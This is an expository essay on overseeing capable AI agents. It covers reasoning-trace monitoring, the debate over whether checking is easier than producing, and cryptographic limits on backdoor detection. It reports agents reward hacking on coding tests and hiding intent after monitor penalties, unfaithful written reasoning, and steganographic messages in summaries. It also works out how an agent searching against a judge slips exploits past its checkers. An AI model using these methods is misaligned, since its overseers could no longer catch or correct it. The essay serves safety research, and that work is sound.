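In its work on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC identified the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that careful judging doesn't rule out a human simulator, a model that gives the answers a person would give. If the trainers never make a mistake, the simulator and a truthful model will give the same answers in training, so training doesn't favor the truthful one. The two will differ only on questions people get wrong, which are the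 questions an overseer needs help with.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* says that for every training strategy ARC had thought of, ARC could describe a case in which the model would answer badly "despite knowing better." ARC was looking for a strategy that works even in the worst case, and it left open whether such cases would arise in practice. An overseer that must recognize every exploit needs the same worst-case guarantee.

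### Whether written reasoning supplies the missing facts

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This gives the overseer a record of the agent's search in ordinary language, so no one has to interpret the network's internal activity. If an agent in the oracle model wrote down the z it had chosen, a copy could read it and confirm the exploit with one query.

An agent's recorded reasoning can help an overseer catch exploits. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. A weaker model used as a monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the agent's actions. The agent often wrote openly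 about what it was going to do. But when the researchers penalized it for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning its intentions.

A model may also leave out the crucial fact without any such pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a note attributing it to a professor. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning explained the answer without mentioning the hint, so a copy that read only the reasoning would not learn what had changed the answer.

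The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded choosing a wrong answer that matched a hint. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of these settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so it gives a model little reason to write a complete account of its reasoning.

Written reasoning is most dependable when a model cannot do the task without it. An agent that has to compare hundreds of arguments will probably need to write some of them down, because it can do only a limited amount of thinking between written words. It can much more easily leave a single-step shortcut out of its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties overseers rely on are weakening, as models solve harder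 problems without written reasoning and get better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. When an agent can do more of its search without writing it down, its copies will have to rediscover more of what it learned.

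## The dispute over whether checking is easier than producing

A copy that has to rediscover what the agent learned might still succeed if checking work is generally much easier than doing it. Many AI researchers think it is, and they often defend amplified oversight with the slogan "verification is easier than generation". In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku and the code behind Instagram as examples. A team of engineers needs years to write that code, but anyone can quickly check whether the website works. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike applies the idea to oversight. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is real.

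People who argue about whether checking is easier than producing often have different kinds of checking in mind. Leike's reviewer confirms a flaw that a model has already located. A visitor to Instagram can confirm that the photographs load, but that doesn't certify that the site has no security holes. Checking can be easier than producing when it means confirming a specific fact, even if it isn't when it means certifying that no flaws exist.

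### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, argued against the idea that checking is easier than producing in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He wrote that people who find this idea obvious are often thinking of P versus NP. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory supports the idea only for those problems, which he called "a less impressive claim".

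His counterexample, in which producing is easier than checking, concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Several commenters thought the comparison was unfair because the producer writes one program of its own choosing, while the checker has to handle every possible program. A checker that received only trivial programs could approve any without loops or recursion. Another commenter pointed out that in complexity theory, checking a solution means checking it together with a proof, which Wentworth's producer hadn't supplied. Checking is easy by design if the checker sends back every program whose proof is too hard to follow.

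One commenter offered a better example, the product of exactly two primes. A computer can multiply two large primes quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to recognize such a product without factoring it. The difficulty depends on the producer choosing the primes at random. If the producer followed a simple procedure with no random choices, the checker could run the same procedure and compare the results. When the producer chooses N random bits, the checker may have to try 2^N possibilities, as in Christiano's oracle model. But the checker can easily confirm the two primes once the producer reveals them, as with the hidden string in that model.

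### Sending back what is unclear

Christiano replied to Wentworth that most people get the intuition that checking is easier than producing from everyday life, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. People can tell that software is useful to them even if they could never have written it.

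He thought the halting example depended on difficult cases that a customer doesn't have to accept. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone delivers a pile 6.0000001 inches tall, you would need precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall" to decide whether it qualifies, or you could ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, you can ask for a different program.

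An overseer can give a low score to anything it cannot understand. It then doesn't have to classify every output correctly, as long as some good outputs are clear enough to earn a high score. Many websites take the same approach. HTML, the language of web pages, can carry code that attacks other visitors and is hard to verify as harmless, so these sites make users write in a simpler format that leaves much less room for such attacks.

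When Wei Dai suggested that an overseer reject anything it doesn't fully understand, Christiano objected that this would rule out useful actions whose reasons are hard to discover. An overseer that wants a program that halts loses nothing by asking for a clearer one, because a simple program is just as good. But an overseer that insists on a network defense it fully understands may get a worse defense.

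Wentworth answered that the main problem was adversarial inputs rather than borderline cases. A checker has to be right about every input it might receive, and an adversary will look for the ones it gets wrong. The overseer won't send back an output that seems clear, and the adversary is looking for outputs that will fool "not only my verifier, but myself."

Wentworth then argued that Christiano's examples point the other way. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, he said, only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing a problem meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Catching fraud is easier than committing it only if investigators may miss most of it. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. He also suspected that everyday experience is a biased sample, because people tend to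 outsource the work they can check.

Christiano replied that if an error in a paper meant a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He agreed that investigators have only a "meaningful probability" of catching a given fraud, but thought that AI delegation needs no more than that.

Suppose that honest work earns an agent 0.5 points on average, an exploit that the overseer misses earns 1 point, and an exploit that it catches loses 10 points. If the overseer catches a fraction p of exploits, an exploit earns 1 − 11p points on average. Honest work earns more when p is above about 4.5%. At that rate, the agent would also receive the penalty often enough during training to learn from it, unlike a penalty that the overseer almost never imposes.

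The calculation assumes that the overseer catches every kind of exploit at the same rate. If it catches one kind only 1% of the time, that kind earns 0.89 points on average, and an agent that learns to tell the kinds apart will prefer that exploit to honest work. Deterrence also isn't enough if a single exploit could do unacceptable damage. Christiano was defending delegation in general here, which is a more modest goal than recognizing every exploit.

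Christiano conceded that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. He attributed this almost entirely to the attacker's freedom to choose where to hide the flaw, which lets the attacker concentrate on one place while the defender has to spread its effort over the whole program. But the defender can delegate the search to AI systems and have people check what they find, because a correct report of a security hole is usually easy to confirm. Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce a program with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

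However, delegating the search doesn't remove the attacker's advantage. Extra computation can offset that advantage when there are thousands of places to look, but not in a case like the oracle model.

### Flaws that nobody has noticed

Wentworth didn't think it meant much that Christiano had never seen such a program. He argued that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to confirm, and that even if someone showed them one, they would struggle to verify that it was a real example. He suggested looking at contests in which programmers write deliberately unreadable code. He also argued that because juries are notoriously unreliable, there must be cases in which one lawyer correctly points out a flaw in the other's argument and an average person cannot tell.

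A commenter questioned the evidence from juries, because courts may explain the criteria for a verdict badly or jurors may ignore them. The evidence would support Wentworth's conclusion only if juries were unreliable at judging the lawyers' arguments, not just at getting the facts of the case right.

Christiano answered that the difficulty of confirming a flaw is a matter of degree. Researchers can look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only an expert can evaluate. They can also ask people to construct hard examples, since the question is whether a slightly superhuman AI could find them. And someone who cannot explain a vulnerability to a skeptic can still prove that it exists by using it to attack the system. Before leaving the discussion, Christiano added that he had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious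 behavior in innocent-looking programs. He found that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

Wentworth's point explains why nobody has seen a flaw that is impossible to confirm, but not why flaws that take a hundred hours to confirm are also missing. Christiano's evidence therefore has some weight for software. But the contest entries are short programs written by people, and a large program written by a highly capable AI might contain flaws that take much longer to understand.

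A critic can also demonstrate a software flaw on a test machine without harming anyone. A critic who correctly predicts that an economic policy will cause a crisis in ten years cannot demonstrate the flaw this way, and the policy's supporters will have answers to every argument. In such cases, confirming a flaw may be nearly as hard as finding it.

### Fixing flaws one at a time

Another participant in the discussion asked Christiano how it would help if every flaw were easy to confirm once a copy reported it. The AI reports a problem, the developers fix it, and this repeats until the AI reports nothing. The developers then still need a reason to believe that the program does exactly what they want, because confirming the reported flaws doesn't show that no others remain.

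The participant added that fixing one flaw can create another. A medical test can avoid false positives by always coming back negative, or false negatives by always coming back positive, but a test that avoids both is much harder to design. A copy could correctly criticize every version of such a test without helping anyone find a good one.

Confirmed reports give some evidence about how many flaws remain. Suppose two reviewers search a program independently and each finds 20 flaws, 10 of which are the same. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found, so it is reasonable to guess that each reviewer finds about half of all the flaws. That would make about 40 in total. Together they have found 30 different flaws, so about 10 would remain.

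This method assumes that a flaw one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. That assumption may fail for copies of the same agent, because they can share blind spots. If the program contains 40 more flaws that no copy can see, two copies will produce the same counts as before, and the developers will again conclude that about 10 flaws remain when the true number is 50.

### Refrigerators and keyboards

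Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), trying to trace most of his differences with Christiano to a single belief. His best guess was that Christiano considers verification generally easy, not just easier than generation. If verification were generally easy, Wentworth thought, delegating AI safety research to AI systems would make sense.

He offered the contents of his house as evidence that checking is not easier than producing. If he researched a random object in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed, and that he would gladly have paid for a better one. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these problems. For example, people with a badly placed desk and screen hold their necks at an awkward angle without thinking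 about it, and only later wonder why their necks are sore.

One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* denied that its description of Christiano's view was "accurate at all", but didn't try to explain the disagreement there. Another explained that the usual claim is comparative. A refrigerator with hidden defects is evidence against it only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the defects. People can tell that a chair is comfortable or that a bottle doesn't leak without knowing how to make either. A third commenter pointed out that almost any product looks improvable to someone who studies it long enough, so the issue is how long that takes. Christiano didn't settle the matter. According to a commenter, he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after joining the US government, so his published writing may not reflect his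 current views.

Wentworth answered that even if most properties are easy to verify, delegation is unsafe if nobody can verify one property that an AI system must have for people to survive it. His candidates included whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it will build another AI, and whether its concept of a human matches ours in unfamiliar situations. A critic replied that strategic deception covers many behaviors, some of which developers can detect, and that catching those would show how prone a training method is to producing deceptive systems.

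The claim that checking is easier than producing is too weak to support the symmetry argument on its own, because an overseer might check a program with a hundredth of the effort of writing it and still miss one exploitable flaw.

But Wentworth's household examples mostly involve buyers without expert help. The engineers who designed the refrigerator may know exactly what is wrong with it, and a shopper who could consult copies of them would learn about many of the defects.

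Some of Wentworth's other examples are harder to dismiss. In one, a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product, which fails if any part is faulty. When the product fails, the worker who made one of the connectors cannot tell whether that part was to blame, and copies of the worker would lack the same information. In another, an AI gives Wentworth a proof that a particular refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to know whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. Copies of the AI can help only if they understand those values better than he does, and even then he would have to take their word for it.

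### An agent that wants a high grade

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, made a more radical objection in two essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. He considered designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's goal is to get a high grade. Such an actor has a reason to search for any plan that the grader overrates. Turner explicitly included approval-directed agents among these designs, as well as approval-based amplification if it produces an agent whose ultimate goal is a high rating.

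He compared two imaginary children whose mother wants them to take school seriously. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about how his mother would evaluate his plans. At first they behave alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher marks to plans that put him near the teacher. He starts doing less schoolwork and spending more time with the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make her give a plan ten million points instead of eight or nine. The first child has no reason to look for such a pattern.

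Turner's argument relies on the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value from many tends to pick one they have overestimated. Suppose that every plan is worth 5 points and that a grader's estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest estimate will be about 6.5 points among 10 plans and about 8.2 among 1,000.

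A grader that knows how large its errors tend to be can correct for this by discounting unusually high estimates. Turner doubted the correction would work for a very wide search, because the search would also find the plans for which it is wrong. He saw much less danger in ordinary decisions, where a person considers perhaps three options and occasionally picks the wrong one.

Turner rejected the idea that making the actor and the grader smarter together would solve the problem. He thought evaluating plans stops being easier than generating them once the generator knows how the grader works and designs plans to exploit it. He suspected that a human-level grader is not robust to a human-level actor and saw no reason why this would improve as both became more intelligent. He was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence,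 and about 90% confident that they will not do so even if the grader is reasonably smarter. He expected less trouble if the actor could choose only from a small set of actions, but thought three paragraphs of English would leave enough room for serious exploits.

These figures describe how sure Turner was, and he supported them with thought experiments, not measurements. One commenter offered charity funders as a real case of human-level graders facing human-level actors. Funders know that some applicants are trying to mislead them and try to make their evaluations harder to fool, yet nobody concludes that funding charities is doomed. Turner answered that funders have to deal with such applicants because they already exist, but someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to add them. This is a good reason to look for a different design, but it doesn't show that the funders' defenses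 fail.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only robust enough that the particular agent it faces cannot exploit its errors. Turner had also assumed a grader that sees only the finished plan. Shah thought a good grader would see all the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the agent's entire training history. It would also reject any plan that made the agent much smarter without improving the grader to match.

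Shah also argued that Turner's alternative, giving the agent good values directly, carries a similar risk. Suppose the developers want an agent that values diamonds. During training, the agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and the developers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. They may end up with an agent that wants pictures of diamonds. To avoid this, they need to know what the agent did and why, which is again the problem of informed oversight.

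Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect, since a person can love their mother for a lifetime without having an exactly correct version of that value. An agent with roughly the right values also wants to avoid mistakes about them, whereas an agent that wants high grades looks for mistakes. Shah agreed that slightly imperfect values could be fine, but worried about values that had come out wrong, like the wish for pictures of diamonds, because the agent would pursue those just as energetically.

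They both expected methods such as iterated amplification to produce agents with goals of their own, not agents that care only about their grades. This limits how much Turner's argument applies to amplified oversight, because an agent with its own goals wouldn't necessarily search for the overseer's errors. But training can still reward the exploits it happens to produce, and may give it goals that the developers never intended.

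### How searching multiplies a small error rate

Shah's condition, that the grader be robust enough for a particular agent, depends on how many outputs the agent can consider. Suppose a fixed judge passes 1 in 10,000 bad outputs. The agent has an accurate model of the judge, so it can test bad outputs privately and submit only one that it knows will pass. If it tests n of them, the chance that at least one passes is

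1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

For 1,000 outputs this is about 10%. For 10,000 it is about 63%, and for 50,000 it is over 99%.

The developers can add copies and reject an output if any copy finds a flaw that the judge confirms. If each copy misses 1 bad output in 10,000 and their errors are independent, two copies will both miss only 1 in 100 million. But if half of the bad outputs that fool one copy fool all of them, at least 1 bad output in 20,000 will pass, however many copies the developers add.

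| Overseer | Bad outputs that pass | Outputs to test for a 63% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two copies, independent errors | 1 in 100 million | 100 million |
| Three copies, independent errors | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Many copies, half of errors shared | 1 in 20,000 | 20,000 |

If each copy misses 1 exploit in 10,000 and the copies' errors are independent, each additional copy forces the agent to search 10,000 times as long for an exploit they all miss. If all the copies share half their errors, the agent needs to search only twice as long to get past a thousand extra copies as to get past one copy alone. One half is an illustrative figure, but any shared fraction limits how much extra copies can help. If the copies share 1% of their errors, the chance that they all miss an exploit can't fall below 1 in a million.

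The calculation treats the tested outputs as independent. If the agent tests 10,000 slight variations of the same program, they may all fail for the same reason, and the agent's chance of success will be lower than 63%. But a capable agent would study the near misses and look for whatever the judge tends to overlook instead of choosing its tests at random, so it might need far fewer than 10,000 attempts.

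The assumption that the agent can predict the judge is unusually plausible when the judge relies on copies of the agent, because the agent can check whether they would notice a flaw by reviewing its own output as they would. Developers can make the judge harder to predict by giving the copies instructions or test results that the agent hasn't seen, or by including a different model among the checkers. They can also update the judge whenever they discover an exploit, although the agent may already have used it by then.

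An agent that cares only about its score may have no preference for bad outputs, in which case the danger also depends on how hard it is to do the task well. In an online discussion of AI-written safety proposals, one participant argued that only a small fraction of the ten-page documents that look like good proposals are good, so it is easier to write one that merely looks good. Another replied that this argument leads to the same conclusion however skilled the evaluator is. The second participant expected fooling people to be easier than doing good work when evaluations are short, but thought good work would soon become easier when evaluations are long and include equally well-informed critics.

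Which of them is right depends on how often the agent's attempts are good. Suppose the judge passes every good output and 1 in 10,000 bad ones, and the agent submits the first output it expects to pass. If 1 in 100 of its attempts is good, about 99% of what it submits will be good. If the task is so hard that only 1 attempt in a million is good, about 99% of what it submits will be exploits. If every copy shares half of the judge's errors, adding more copies would lower that figure only to about 98%, however many are added.

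## What complexity theory and cryptography establish

Those figures are based on the assumption that the judge passes 1 bad output in 10,000. On some tasks, even a weak overseer can avoid being fooled. On others, if certain widely held assumptions are true, no overseer with a realistic amount of computation can do much better than guessing. Which case a task falls into depends on which part of the work is hard and on whether a good output or a bad one comes with a witness, meaning evidence that can be checked efficiently.

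| Situation | Example | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer is hard and confirming it is easy | Sudoku, satisfiability | Check answers it could never have found |
| Producing an output is easy and locating its hidden ingredients is hard | Multiplying two large primes | Very little, unless the agent reveals them |
| A good output has a witness | A delivery route that fits into eight hours | Reject any output that comes without one |
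| Only a bad output has a witness | A hidden message | Ask for the witness, which the agent has no reason to hand over |

A task can belong in more than one row.

### Answers that are hard to find

Suppose you are choosing dinner guests from a list of 100 people, subject to several hundred conditions. Each condition lists three possibilities, at least one of which must hold, such as "Ann comes, Bob comes or Carla stays away". Computer scientists call this kind of problem 3-satisfiability, or 3-SAT. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible guest lists, but a computer can check any one of them against all the conditions in an instant.

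The overseer doesn't need copies of the agent or much intelligence to check a guest list the agent submits, but if the agent reports that no list satisfies the conditions, the overseer has no evidence beyond that report.

### Outputs that are easy to produce

One multiplication confirms that 1,009 and 1,013 are factors of 1,022,117. Someone who has only 1,022,117 and wants to find them might divide it by 2, 3, 5 and each following prime. The first 168 divisions would fail, because 1,009 is the 169th prime.

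A computer can still multiply two thousand-bit primes, of about 300 digits each, in a tiny fraction of a second. The product has about 600 digits, and finding its factors by trying every possible prime would mean testing about 10^298 of them. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but these also become impractical as the numbers grow. An Anthropic engineer used the company's model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026). Claude helped by coordinating computing capacity, not by discovering a new algorithm.

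Multiplying large random primes, like computing SHA-256, is a candidate one-way function, meaning that it is easy to compute but believed to be hard to invert. Christiano's oracle model is an idealized version of a one-way function. Whether this asymmetry hurts the overseer depends on whether the agent's secret counts for or against the output.

### When the overseer can demand a witness

Suppose the overseer asks for a number that is the product of three primes, each 1,000 bits long. The agent could cheat by multiplying two 1,500-bit primes. The overseer can quickly establish that the result isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to count its prime factors. An honest agent can list the three primes, because it chose them. The overseer can reject any number that comes without such a list, and can check a list by testing that each factor is prime and that their product is the number. A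 cheating agent can't supply a valid list, because every number has only one factorization into primes.

The same policy works for many practical claims. An agent that advises a delivery company to accept a contract for 40 stops in eight hours can attach a route. If the overseer can confirm that the route fits into eight hours, it doesn't need to know how the agent found it or whether a copy could have found it. But the witness has to cover everything the overseer cares about, and a route that fits into eight hours might leave the driver no time for a break.

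### When only a bad output has a witness

Suppose the overseer wants a 2,000-bit number that nobody knows how to factor, which some cryptographic systems need. A dishonest agent can multiply two secret primes and submit the product. The number is worthless because the agent knows its factors, and revealing the two primes would prove this. An honest agent would draw random numbers until it had one it couldn't factor, but it couldn't prove that it didn't know the factors. If the overseer demanded an explanation, both agents would say they had drawn the number at random and couldn't factor it.

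In the standard example, an agent summarizes a news article and chooses the wording so that the summary also carries a hidden message to someone who shares a secret key. Anyone with the key can extract the message and confirm that the summary is an exploit. If the scheme for hiding the message is good enough, the summary looks just like an honest one to everyone else. An agent that wrote an honest summary has no key to hand over, and a failed search for a message doesn't show that there is none.

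Requiring agents to show their work is a good policy if honest agents can do it and dishonest ones can't, as with the three primes. But an agent that hid a message in its summary can also produce plausible notes and drafts. An overseer that accepts them will let the message through, while one that insists on proof that the summary contains no message will reject honest summaries too.

The overseer could avoid this dilemma by allowing the agent fewer choices. A 200-word summary with two equally good options for each word can carry 200 bits, or 25 characters of text. If the agent had to pick one of 16 fixed replies, each reply could carry at most four bits. A thousand replies could still carry 500 characters, and the company would no longer get summaries. A rule that accepted only programs with a complete proof of safety would exclude nearly all the software people now use.

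Sometimes the overseer can change the task so that honest work does have a witness. It could supply a random phrase and require the agent to compute the 2,000-bit number from it by a fixed public procedure, which the overseer could repeat to check the result. The designers of SHA-256 similarly took its constants from the square and cube roots of the first primes, so that anyone could see they hadn't picked numbers that hid a weakness. This works because it leaves the agent no choice to exploit, so it doesn't suit a task like writing a summary, where choosing the words is a large part of the work. A trusted model could paraphrase the summary, which would destroy a message hidden in the wording but not one hidden in the selection of facts.

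Copies of the agent have an unusual advantage in decoding hidden messages when the intended reader is another copy with no private channel to the agent. The key must then be in the weights or in text that both have seen, so an overseer's copy with the same weights and text could also decode the message, although it might choose not to report it. If the agent picked the key at random and passed it to the reader through a private channel, the overseer's copies would have no advantage.

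### A game about backdoors

Suppose the agent's file-storage program handles every upload correctly, except that anyone who uploads a file with one secret name gains full control of the machine. Programmers call this a backdoor and the secret name its trigger. A reviewer who inspects the program in advance has to search all possible names for the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant backdoors in machine learning models that no efficient inspection will detect. A monitor that examines each upload as it arrives has an easier task, because it only has to recognize the trigger when someone uses it.

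Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out when such a monitor can succeed. They defined a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from some class of functions, each of which takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. The attacker also decides how likely each input is.
2. A random draw from those inputs determines the trigger, x*.
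3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a second function, f*, from the same class. This function must give the opposite answer to f on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f and a new random input, or f* and the trigger. The defender has to tell which.

The attacker knows the defender's method from the start. The defender receives a complete description of one function, along with the input and the function's answer. It can also run that function on more random inputs, but it never sees the other function. It would win half the time by guessing.

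If the attacker knew the trigger when choosing f, it could pick an f that returns 1 only on the trigger and an f* that returns 1 only on some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function that returns 1 on a single random input, along with an unrelated input on which the function returns 0, so it could not tell f from f*. Drawing the trigger after the attacker has committed to f prevents this.

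### What an unlimited defender can do

With unlimited time, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on ε and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions, which measures how varied the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of all rules of the form "flag files larger than t bytes" has a VC dimension of 1, because some of these rules flag a given file and others don't, but none flags the smaller of two files and passes the larger.

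If the VC dimension is d, the defender can win almost every game when ε is much smaller than 1/d. It runs the function it received on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the answers, and uses the new function to predict the answer on the suspicious input. If the received function has a backdoor, the sample will probably miss the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the prediction will probably match the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and reports a backdoor if the result differs from the received function's answer.

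The proof implies that, with enough votes, this method fails in at most about 15dε of games, where d is the dimension of the class and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes. For a class of dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in a billion, this bound is about one game in 67,000.

If ε is about 1/d or more, the attacker can prevent the defender from reliably doing well. The attacker chooses d equally likely inputs on which the class allows every pattern of answers, assigns each input a random answer, and later flips the answer on the trigger. The answers on the other inputs then contain no information about the trigger's original answer.

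### Learnability, circuits and decision trees

The unlimited defender's method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders that must be quick, meaning they run in polynomial time. They used a standard definition of learning called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if a quick algorithm, given random examples of any function in the class, can with high probability find a rule that nearly always predicts the function's output. For such a class, a quick defender can use that algorithm to make its predictions, and the rest of the method stays the same. The defender succeeds when the backdoor changes a small enough fraction of inputs.

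Learning isn't always necessary for catching backdoors, though. The paper describes a class of random functions that no fast algorithm can learn but whose backdoors are easy to catch. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no nearly identical function to switch to. Even if the attacker can change a function's answer on one input, the defender can check the function's description to see whether it received that input.

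Small decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines either which bit to check next or the final output. The defender counts how many bits the tree checks on the suspicious input and reports a backdoor if there are too many.

Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints and all inputs are equally likely. Only 1 input in 2^k reaches a given endpoint that is k questions deep, so the chance that a random input takes more than 30 questions is less than one in two million. Suppose also that the attacker may change at most 1 input in 2^61. If the trigger takes a questions in f and b questions in f*, at least 1 input in 2^(a+b) follows the same path as the trigger in both trees. The functions disagree on all of these inputs, so a + b must be at least 61. The attacker chose f before seeing the trigger, so a is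 almost certainly 30 or less. In that case b is at least 31, and the defender catches the backdoor.

This takes no longer than running the tree once, which is faster than any learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic, because it checks how the function computed its answer. But this defense relies on the inputs being uniformly random. Under another distribution, ordinary inputs might often take 40 questions.

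Circuits are networks of simple logical gates that can carry out any computation of a fixed size, including a run of a neural network. An attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input, the trigger, so that a quick defender wins barely more than half the games, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger. The proof assumes that one-way functions and a quick "indistinguishability obfuscator" both exist. Such an obfuscator scrambles a circuit without changing what it does. If two circuits of the same size behave identically, nobody can quickly tell which of them a scrambled circuit came from.

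| Class of functions | Defender's time | Result for sufficiently rare backdoors | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension d | Unlimited | Defender nearly always wins | None |
| Efficiently learnable | Polynomial | Defender nearly always wins | None |
| Small decision trees | One run of the tree | Defender nearly always wins | Uniformly random inputs |
| Circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial | Defender does little better than guessing | One-way functions and an obfuscator |

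A defender who extends the decision-tree method to circuits by looking for unusual activity at individual gates can miss the trigger. In an example the paper credits to Thomas Read, two logical formulas disagree on only one input, the trigger, yet each possible pattern at every gate of the altered formula occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs. The paper leaves open whether a quick defense exists for circuits with only a few layers of gates.

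In 2025, Ball and colleagues proved under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### When both sides have the same computing power

An attacker can still have the advantage when the defender has equal computing power. If both have unlimited time, the defender nearly always catches a rare enough backdoor, even in a circuit. Suppose the inputs have 256 bits and each circuit can be described in a million bits. The VC dimension is then at most a million, and if a backdoor affects only one input, an unlimited defender would miss it less than once in 10^69 games. The defender therefore has the information it needs to detect the backdoor, but can't extract it quickly.

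If both sides are limited to polynomial time, the attacker wins on circuits, because its construction runs in polynomial time. A defender with a thousand times as much computation would do no better, since a thousand times a polynomial is still a polynomial. On efficiently learnable functions and small decision trees, however, a polynomial-time defender beats even an attacker with unlimited time.

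This is a problem for the symmetry argument. In the circuit game, as in the oracle model, equal abilities aren't enough, because the defender doesn't know the attacker's random choices and so lacks informed oversight. Christiano and colleagues point out that the defender could easily detect the trigger if it had the secret key the attacker used to build the circuit.

The paper uses backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it seems to be in training. Here f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. The analogy is imperfect because real triggers aren't drawn at random, as they are in the game. A defense that learns a replacement model might work in the game only because of that random draw. In practice, the replacement might also be deceptive, because it would come from a learning process similar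 to the one that produced the deceptive model. Copies of an agent can likewise share its blind spots. Real developers also have an advantage over the defender in the game, since they can examine the whole training process.

### The state of the hardness assumptions

P versus NP is still open. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that none of the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI had just released brought it closer to a solution. If someone proved that P equals NP and found a practical algorithm, one-way functions would not exist, and copies could quickly find two secret primes or any other short witness that is quick to confirm. A proof that P and NP differ would not establish that one-way functions exist, because they require random cases to be hard and the proof would show only that some cases are.

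The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, was refuted in October 2026. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow explains that an algorithm from OpenAI beats this limit, with an exponent that grows like n · log log n / √(log n), slightly slower than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, with a machine-checked proof.

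The result removes the support for many lower bounds on running time that were proved by assuming the hypothesis, although those bounds may still be true. It doesn't provide a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, so one-way functions may still exist. It also gives no faster method for some other well-known problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

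An overseer would gain nothing from the algorithm in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

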